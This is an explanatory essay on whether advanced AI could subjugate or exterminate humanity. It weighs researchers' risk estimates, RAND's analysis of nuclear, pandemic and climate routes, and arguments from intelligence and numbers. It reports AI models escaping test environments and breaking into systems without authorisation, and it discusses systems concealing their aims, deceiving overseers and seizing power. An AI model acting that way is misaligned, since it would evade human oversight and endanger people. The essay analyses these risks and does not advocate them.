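# Could Advanced AI Enslave or Wipe Out Humanity, and How Soon?

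## What is being asked, and how does it differ from asking what AI wants?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or subjugate humanity. The argument reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In posts on the social network X, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his reply: "we really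 do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was Hubinger's own, not the company's. According to NDTV, he also said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

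Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof, such as emails, screenshots or a project that a regulator could shut down. Forlini credited Coxon with surrendering his Anthropic shares ahead of the company's stock market listing, which makes it hard to read the warning as a sales pitch. But his sincerity isn't evidence of what a machine could do. Coxon and Hubinger reported a belief and a number, but in the posts that made the news, neither spelled out the steps by which everyone would die, so outsiders have little to check.

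### Could and would

Anyone who estimates the probability that AI will kill all humans has to answer two questions. The capability question is whether an AI system could do a given harm if it, or someone using it, tried. The motive question is whether the system or its user would try.

Coxon's remarks that autumn address both capability and motive. On capability, he wrote that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", as quoted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Mint's *'They want to slow down'* includes a remark about motive, in which he told an interviewer that companies are building a superhuman mind "without understanding what it wants". He raised both concerns before the New York City Council on October 5, testifying that developers cannot prevent AI systems from forming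 goals of their own and lack the safeguards to stop the systems from acting on those goals. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) also reports that he thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the questions more clearly. In a January 2026 essay, he compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so". This is a claim about power that leaves motive open, so a sceptic can dispute it without holding any view about the inner workings of AI systems.

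Saying that an AI system "wants" a result is shorthand for saying that it steers toward that result. The word does not imply feelings, malice or consciousness. A system could harm people simply because they stood in the way of some other task.

A little arithmetic shows why the split matters. Roughly,

chance of the disaster = chance that the power exists × chance that, if it exists, an AI system or a person uses it that way and succeeds.

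Two forecasters could both see a 10% chance that AI will gain the power to kill everyone within ten years and then use it, but for different reasons. The first is 90% sure that AI will gain the power, and sees a one-in-nine chance that it would then kill everyone. The second sees only a one-in-nine chance that AI gains the power, but is 90% sure that it would then kill everyone. Better alignment research would reassure the first forecaster a great deal. The second would need evidence about robots, laboratories and power stations, which bears on whether AI could gain the power at all. Hubinger's post gave one overall number without separating these two probabilities.

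### Which systems, which harms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools or machines. For example, a system that finds a flight, pays for it and rebooks when the airline cancels is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to book the flight is not. The difference matters for safety because, as Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* explained, an agent that browses the internet, runs code and works with little supervision has many more opportunities to behave in ways its makers did not expect than a program that only answers questions.

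AI could become dangerous before it reaches the superintelligence that Hubinger fears. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September 2026 that an AI system would not have to beat people in every field to be dangerous, only in enough of them. A system that was mediocre at physics but unmatched at breaking into computers and persuading people might be a greater threat than a well-rounded genius.

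An AI system needs physical reach as well as skill to affect the material world. Its physical reach consists of the machines, infrastructure, weapons and people through which it can act. Examples include a warehouse robot it controls, a water plant whose controls it has broken into, and a laboratory technician who mixes substances according to instructions it emailed.

The harms also need separate names, because people use "doom" to mean very different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

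Extinction is the death of every human being. It would happen if, for example, engineered plagues killed nearly everyone and machines then hunted down the survivors in remote villages and submarines. A plague that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because about 80 million people would survive.

Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. For example, AI systems might come to run the banks, the armies and the power grid, and stay on after a parliament votes to switch them off. People would have lost the ability to change course, even though nobody had died and daily life might still be comfortable.

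Here, "enslaving" humanity means subjugation, the condition of people who stay alive under AI rule they cannot end. The rulers might decide where people live and crush every revolt with drones. They might also force people to work, for example in the mines and chip factories that the machines depend on, but subjugation does not require forced labour.

The outcomes can follow one another. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote, "If that happens then most people could die." In this scenario takeover comes first and mass death may follow, but the death of "most people" is not extinction. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if a person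 used an AI system to design a weapon that killed everyone, including its owner.

### What an AI system would need

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, is the most careful attempt to study what AI could do separately from what it would want. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They judged that killing everyone would be very hard for AI but not impossible.

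Along the way they identified four things that an AI system would need:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that the method of killing depends on, for instance missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. The ability to carry on without human support, because the killing would have to continue after society, and with it the upkeep of power stations and data centres, had begun to collapse.

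Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but having all four would not guarantee success. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. RAND published the study well before the agents of late 2026 existed, but the list has dated very little because it covers what an attempt would require, not how close any system has come.

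Only an AI system's aim is a matter of values. Control of physical systems, skill at persuasion and concealment, and independence from human upkeep are forms of power that it could have or lack regardless of what it wanted.

RAND's team held that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for such long and elaborate campaigns. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, but it would not have to value extinction for its own sake. It might pursue extinction as a step toward something else, such as making sure that nobody could ever switch it off. Even a system with quite mundane final goals could arrive at that aim, so this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds.

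The list is also specific to extinction and would need changes to fit the other outcomes. An AI system that ruled over people could make them do the maintenance, so subjugation might not require a system that can survive without humans.

### When the power is missing, and when it is there

An AI system with bad values cannot cause extinction unless it also has power. Suppose a system would kill everyone if it could, but it cannot leave one company's computers and can affect the outside world only through a screen whose readers ignore its advice. That system would not endanger humanity.

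This may describe part of the present situation. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said in September that the field has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). If Marks is right, and Hubinger is right that present models pose little risk, then the low risk probably owes a good deal to the models' limited abilities, and that protection lasts only while their abilities remain limited.

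Even if an AI system with this power were perfectly obedient, the danger would remain, because a person could supply the motive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reprints a passage from RAND's report that calls extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that actor could be a human being. A human accomplice could also help meet the other requirements by renting the laboratory, signing for the deliveries and lying to the inspectors.

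Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse such requests, so a "well-behaved" model is one that refuses the wrong users every time, in every copy, rather than one that simply does what the user says. That is difficult to guarantee for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Very few people want everybody dead, including themselves and their families, so human misuse looks likelier to cause a catastrophe than extinction. But more than a billion people use AI, which makes it more likely that some of them do want this.

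Studying power apart from motive is also useful in practice, because in an emergency nobody may know the motive. In a crisis exercise that RAND designed, players advising an American president first faced a cyberattack by an unknown party. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives". The players still had to recommend a response, and they had to base it on what the agents were able to do.

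### Where the two questions run together

The separation is imperfect, mainly because people give AI systems much of their power. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, the danger begins when a government deliberately puts AI models into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Officials who trusted the models could take that step even if the models were not brilliant. A company that lets an agent move money, or a hospital that lets one order drugs, extends AI's physical reach in the same way on a smaller scale.

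People give more access to AI systems they trust, and they trust systems that behave well. According to Nolan, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If the executives are right, each generation will be given more access than the last, and the rare failures will occur in systems with more access. A model that behaved well only while people were watching would be given the same access as one that always behaved well. So an AI's motives, or at least what people believe about them, affect what it is able to do.

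Companies may also give AI systems access for reasons other than trust. Marks told the same reporter that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. Under that pressure, they may grant access well before they have good reason to trust the systems.

The incidents of July 2026 show how hard it can be to separate evidence about AI's motives from evidence about its capabilities and the access people give it. Two OpenAI models escaped a contained test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. Marks stressed that no one had asked for any of this, which makes it evidence about motive, in the limited sense of what a system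 will do in pursuit of a task. It is also evidence about capability, since the break-ins worked. The access people had given the models is part of the explanation too. By Anthropic's account, which Eastern Eye summarised, its models were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards in misconfigured test environments. In a better-configured test, models with the same skills and tendencies would have had far less power to do harm.

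## Why might intelligence or sheer numbers give AI power over people?

An AI system begins as software on computers that people own and can switch off. Researchers who think such software could still gain power over everyone make two main arguments. The first is that a system far more intelligent than people would outwit them. The second is that systems no more intelligent than people could win because there would be so many of them. The arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises, so a good objection to one may not refute the other.

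### The argument from superior intelligence

The best-known version of the argument that intelligence could give AI power over people is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It usually starts by comparing people with chimpanzees. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than a person, yet the survival of wild chimpanzees depends on what people do with forests. Proponents argue that people have this power because they are more intelligent, and that if they built an AI that surpassed them as they surpass chimpanzees, human survival would depend on what the AI did.

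*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that broke down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who argued that AI will reach and then surpass human intelligence. They reasoned that a vastly more intelligent system can model people, predict what they will do and exploit those predictions, so people cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does.

Bostrom argued that better thinking could turn into power through a set of "cognitive superpowers", which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). A system with these powers could break into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design weapons that are cheap, quick to build and strong enough to defeat armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and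 stop. A system that started out good only at AI research could gain the other abilities through recursive self-improvement.

Sceptics often ask how such a system would win, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of a detailed scenario does not count against the argument. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use the example of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as AI systems that steer events in the real world get smarter, it likewise becomes harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will get the results they steer toward.

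Teamwork would not be enough for humans to beat AI at chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* includes a bet that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would beat all the world's grandmasters even if they worked together and took a day over each move. Nobody has run that match, but few chess players would bet on the grandmasters.

### Do the comparisons hold?

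Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the comparison with other animals is wrong about where human power comes from. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he inherits what earlier generations worked out, and because banks, markets and the internet let him cooperate with strangers. Human history fits this explanation, since humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, then became enormously more powerful in the last few thousand without any comparable change in their brains.

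Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the 20th century, worked on it.

Grace acknowledges that some fields are different. If the best mathematician can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, humanity cannot solve a ten either, so a system slightly better than that mathematician has overtaken everyone. AI has begun to do this in mathematics. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, noted in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (September 2026) that AI had recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems known. Mathematics requires little besides thought, but a weapons programme also needs mines, factories and test sites.

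Her objection weakens the idea of a lone AI genius more than the conclusion that AI could gain power over people. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If those abilities are the real sources of power, AI may be at least as well placed to gain it as the simple argument suggests. But she doubts whether AI systems would also get the other things Bob has, such as legal rights, wages, and people who take him seriously.

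Another weakness of the chess analogy is that both players start with the same pieces, while an AI system that turned against people would start with far less than they have. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal measured how much a head start is worth by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100, an ordinary amateur's level, and Stockfish's at 3,549. Under the rating formula, those ratings imply that he had a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning with equal pieces.

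| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | Amateur's lead in material | Amateur's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| The queen | 30% | about 90% |

"Material" here means the total value of a player's pieces on the usual points scale. The amateur found the games with queen odds easy because he avoided blunders and traded pieces at every chance, which left Stockfish with too few pieces to set traps. With rook odds, he lost about 20 games before his first draw and needed about 30 more before his first win. A rook sits in the corner for much of the game, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms and reduce his lead before the extra rook came into play.

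The rook games suggest that humanity's larger resources may not be enough to protect it. Armies and power stations help only if people use them in time and with skill. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, says an extra knight is worth far more to a strong player than to a beginner. Real conflict also involves secrets, betrayal and new technology, all of which favour the smarter side. But the gap in resources could be much larger than a queen's advantage in chess, particularly if people discover a hostile system while it still depends on them for electricity.

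A reader replied under the post that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would not reveal itself before it had secured victory. That is a serious point, but a system that must look harmless cannot openly build an army, so it has to win with whatever it can gather unnoticed.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity even if it never gets much cleverer than a capable human. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people would be right to worry about them and that AI systems could become such a population.

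The numbers come from a peculiarity of AI: a model costs vastly more to develop than to run. Researchers measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. Karnofsky drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an attempt to estimate how much computing human-level AI would take. He assumed that a system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Then:

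10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 317 million years

The computing that trained the system could instead run about 317 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A copy that runs continuously works 8,760 hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 for a full-time employee, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

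The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the machines used for training could run 317 million copies. If they did the same amount of computation in four months, they could run about 950 million.

Small changes to the assumptions change the answer a great deal. Karnofsky's training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available in 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. Her central figures for both give 10^29 ÷ 10^15 = 10^14 seconds, or about 3.2 million copies for a year. That would be a workforce comparable in size to the US armed forces, not a rival to humanity. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would raise his number, since on those assumptions human-level AI needs much more training and comes later. But if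 human-level AI needed only 10^27 FLOP to train, and as much computing to run as Karnofsky supposed, the training hardware would support about 317,000 copies for a year, about as many people as a large company employs.

Karnofsky thinks the first batch of AI copies could add to their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching how to run more copies on the same machines. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. He thinks their population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

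Karnofsky doubts that unplugging the servers would stop AI systems for long, because they could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or feed a company false signs of useful work while using its computers for their own ends. He also rejects the hope that rival companies' AI systems would keep one another in check. If AI systems everywhere have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate, he argues, the outcome depends on the total strength of AI against the total strength of humans.

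Much of the argument depends on that "if". A company could run 300 million copies to write software and answer customers, and their labour would serve the company unless they turned against it. Grace makes the general point that one has to ask how much of the new thinking serves the AI systems' own goals, and how much of that goes into taking power. Copies of one model might share an aim because they come out of the same training, but it is harder to see why systems from competing companies would side with each other against their owners. Karnofsky compares them to the population before a revolution, which avoids doomed, isolated attacks until it sees an opportunity to act together. But revolutionaries usually share a grievance, and he deliberately sets aside the question of why AI systems would have one.

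Grace points out that corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people keep them more or less under control. One reason is that corporations consist of people, who can leak a document or refuse an order. A company staffed by copies of a disloyal AI model would lack that safeguard.

### The premises each argument needs

The argument from intelligence could hold without the comparison to chimpanzees, but it requires that AI can become much better than the best humans at the skills that win conflicts, such as persuasion, hacking and weapon design. It also requires that AI can turn those skills into resources before people notice and use their own. Stockfish shows that a program can far surpass the best humans at chess, but it is given its pieces at the start of each game and never has to acquire them.

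For AI to gain power over people through numbers alone, it would have to match them at nearly every kind of remote work, though it would not need superhuman skill. Copying a system also copies its gaps, so if one copy cannot do an essential step, a million copies cannot do it either. The copies would also need enough hardware, a shared aim that sets them against people, and a base from which people could not remove them.

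### How much can extra intelligence achieve?

Some tasks leave no room for greater intelligence to help. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. Other tasks run into physical limits. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require measurements about a thousand times more precise (2^10 = 1,024), which more thought cannot supply. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that if events in a struggle for world domination are that uncertain, the smarter side may win on average over a very long time but gain little in any single contest.

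However, chaos limits prediction more than control. A pilot cannot forecast each gust but can correct for it, and an AI system that watched events closely and reacted quickly could similarly adjust to events it had not predicted. Chaos also makes it harder for people to stop such a system.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism of AI hype, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI should be unable to do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think trained people, especially in teams with simple software tools, are already close to the limit in both. They stress self-interest because experiments often measure something easier. One study tested whether people could be persuaded to act at their own expense by asking them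 to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily and which is much easier than persuading a technician to help with a massacre.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects, sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how the standard in forecasting kept rising, from professional pundits to the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and then to teams with better methods for combining their estimates. An observer at any stage could have mistaken the current best for the maximum. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, because human ability includes the use of tools, so better AI improves people's abilities as well as those of their artificial rivals. They also think that being able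 to do enormous amounts of calculation gives a machine little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

Using AI tools to keep up with advanced AI protects people only if the tools are reliable. If the tools worked against them, as Karnofsky supposes, people would lose their help when they most needed it. AI tools would be a better defense against a single rogue system if the other systems were reliable.

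New technology also takes time because it has to be tested in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing drugs and economic policies requires experiments on people, which no society would let AI developers scale up rapidly. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill. AI Futures Project responds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars took that long because their software learned poorly from each hour on the road. That is a fair answer about driving, but a system that learned more from every trial, though it would need fewer of them, would still have to wait for cells to grow or for a drug's side effects to appear. Grace suggests that if people are already close to the limits in many fields, AI might bring a brief golden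 age of science, with very fast progress only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which it is not in medicine. She guesses that a lot of room remains above the human level, though she does not find this obvious.

Diminishing returns could also limit the advantage. Grace observes that a fork is already about as good as it can be, so twice the design talent would not make it twice as useful. In a conflict, however, a modest lead over the opponent can decide the outcome, even when both sides are far from perfect or very close to it. Grace counts competitive tasks among those where AI could plausibly pull ahead, although AI attackers might face equally capable AI defenders.

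### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems more power, and then growing power leads to a loss of control. They say people who expect superintelligence are usually pessimistic about blocking the first step, and rely instead on alignment to keep powerful systems from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would block that step by limiting what even a very capable system has permission to do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of those limits lie outside the software, so a system could not remove them simply by improving its own design.

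Walsh makes a similar point in CNA, objecting that Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligence turns the planet into paperclips, "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that paperclip factories need planning permission, neighbours would sue, and activists would block the bulldozers. He cites growing resistance to data centres as a real example.

Such friction works best against a conspicuous project that needs official consent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could instead hack its way to weapons, find resources without human help, and embed itself in power grids and financial networks until shutting it down became too disruptive. This shows how a system might get around the law, but it assumes the system is capable enough to succeed at every stage, which is part of what the sceptics dispute. Stolen passwords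 would give it access to computers, but it would still need a way to do physical work such as construction.

AI systems may not need to steal much, because people will hand them power. Companies build data centres despite protests because they expect to profit from them. In Karnofsky's main scenario, humans do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful for the same reason, and they put it in charge of business decisions, robots and eventually weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even specialised systems could become dangerous if people deployed them widely and let them influence important decisions.

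Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be more careful. A system would first have to prove itself in less important jobs, and one that took its orders too literally would fail there. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This argument is persuasive about clumsy systems, but much less so about a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that possibility as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can handle.

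AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospitals, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show how readily people take advice from AI. Letting AI act without human approval is a bigger step, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription.

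The military may be the hardest case for the sceptics. AI Futures Project counts the military, governments and AI companies among the most important users of AI, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because its capabilities are classified and it has its own dynamics. Their case for gradual, well-supervised delegation therefore does not cover the organisations that could give an AI system direct control of weapons.

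## Could AI kill every human being?

Direct control of weapons would let an AI system kill a great many people. Killing everyone would be much harder, because people live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and a small group of survivors could in time repopulate the world. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon began RAND's 2025 study expecting humans to be "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have, as Vermeer put it in Scientific American.

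Vermeer's team framed that expectation as a hypothesis that a single good counterexample would refute. For nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, they worked out how AI might cause the disaster and whether anyone would survive. Forecasters more often estimate a probability, commonly between 0 and 10% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the team doubted that such figures help policymakers.

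### Nuclear war, disease and heat

Some people would most likely survive even if an AI system somehow launched all the world's nuclear weapons. Vermeer's team disagreed with the view that these weapons could end human life, which a September 2026 CNN report on Scripps News described as the general understanding. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Launching them all would cause explosions, radioactive fallout and a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight. But to kill all of the world's approximately 8.3 billion people, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 on average, and scattered villages have far fewer people than that.

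The team also considered indirect effects. Even if the weapons exploded over the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. But a disaster smaller than that meteor could still wipe out a species. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. The finding about nuclear weapons therefore can't be much firmer than "most likely."

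An AI system would also have to get the weapons fired. Even if no government gave AI a role in launch decisions, it might use political messages or false technical signals to mislead the people who can order a launch, or it might break into the launch systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND's researchers concluded that strict safeguards prevent all this "at present", though closer integration or unauthorised access could change that.

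Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and that someone had to bring in on a USB drive. But Stuxnet also shows that malware can reach a disconnected facility if a person carries it in.

RAND's findings on disease were less reassuring. Past plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without ending any large society for good, but an engineered disease could be far deadlier. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. If it infected everyone alive:

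8.3 billion × (1 − 0.9999) = 8.3 billion × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors

Vermeer estimates that humanity would need at least a few thousand survivors to eventually recover. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people.

The team nevertheless judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. They stopped short of a firmer conclusion because some communities would isolate themselves once they heard the news, and the AI system would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. In a passage that The Sociable reprints, the researchers say they could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

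Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. If AI only sped up ordinary climate change, people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would heat the Earth until no natural environment could support human life. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

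It is only a potential falsification because the gases would kill people no matter who made them, and the researchers could not say how AI would be instrumental. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide both the factories and their purpose. If it secretly controlled an industry a tenth the size of the plastics industry, making the gases could take several years. During that time, suppliers, inspectors and the scientists who monitor the atmosphere would all have to miss what was happening or fail to stop it. The claim that nobody would survive also assumes that people could not stay alive in cooled, sealed shelters. That seems reasonable over centuries, since today's submarines and polar stations depend on outside supplies.

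### The people who are hard to reach

Reaching everyone may be harder than killing those who are reached, which the 99.99% figure can obscure. A disease that killed every person it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.3 million people alive. Making it deadlier would not help the attacker, because someone would still have to find and reach the survivors.

This is the main reason RAND's team is cautious about disease and thinks an attacker would need to follow up the first attack. The survivors would include people on remote islands, ships at sea and families shut in with stored food. By then they would know that something was trying to kill them, or at least that strangers were dangerous. A very fast attack would give them less time to hide, but some would already be isolated when it began.

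*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* builds this point into the way it estimates risk. Evidence that AI could cause a global disaster is not evidence that nobody would survive it, so anyone who predicts extinction has to support both claims. For extinction by way of a catastrophe:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × chance that nobody survives it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a pandemic that destroys civilisation, and a 2% chance that such a pandemic would leave no survivors. The chance of extinction by that route is 0.2%. New evidence that AI could design a terrible disease might double the first number without changing the second. A convincing account of how machines would track down people in the Amazon or the Arctic would do more to raise the second.

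Human resilience has limits, though. RAND's researchers note that an attacker could combine methods. A disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered. They add that a small, impoverished population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A few thousand people may in principle be enough to restart the species, but they would be far worse off scattered over five continents, with no way to find one another, than living together in one fertile valley.

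Surviving for a year or two therefore doesn't guarantee survival for good, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says any estimate must state its time span. The time span could matter a great deal if the attacker were an AI system. Human armies get tired and governments change their minds, but a system that could keep itself going might search for survivors for decades, and hiding is a better defence against a single attack than against a long search. A system that already ruled the survivors would have no deadline for killing them.

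Extinction might not require killing. If nobody could have children, humanity would eventually die out, though *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that it would not be extinct until the last person died of old age. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only futures in which most or all humans are killed, and leaves out infertility and falling birth rates. It includes unintentional killing, which RAND's team excluded from each of its scenarios.

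Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way AI could kill everyone. Escaped AI systems with the goal of running more computers, and no regard for people, might rebuild the world for that purpose until humans could no longer live in it. Everyone would die as a side effect, much as animals die when people clear a forest. RAND's team ruled out accidental extinction only for the three methods it studied, which do not include Soares's scenario. In his scenario, AI would need industrial power on a planetary scale before it could endanger everyone.

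### The dispute over biology

Disease gets the most attention of the known methods because a pathogen multiplies by itself. In principle, one laboratory could start a worldwide outbreak, whereas the gases require a whole industry. People disagree about how an AI system would turn a computer design into a real organism.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter and more strategic system would only have to give bad advice to people who trusted it. Soares thinks it might not need to trick anyone, because it could create its own life forms in an automated laboratory.

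Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks this leaves out the hard part. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order of the pieces, the temperature and the surroundings all matter and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He says that if biology were as simple as having a good design, designing drugs would be very easy. Xing also notes that chemical weapon designs have long been online, yet such weapons are rare, which he attributes to laws, police and control of the supply chain.

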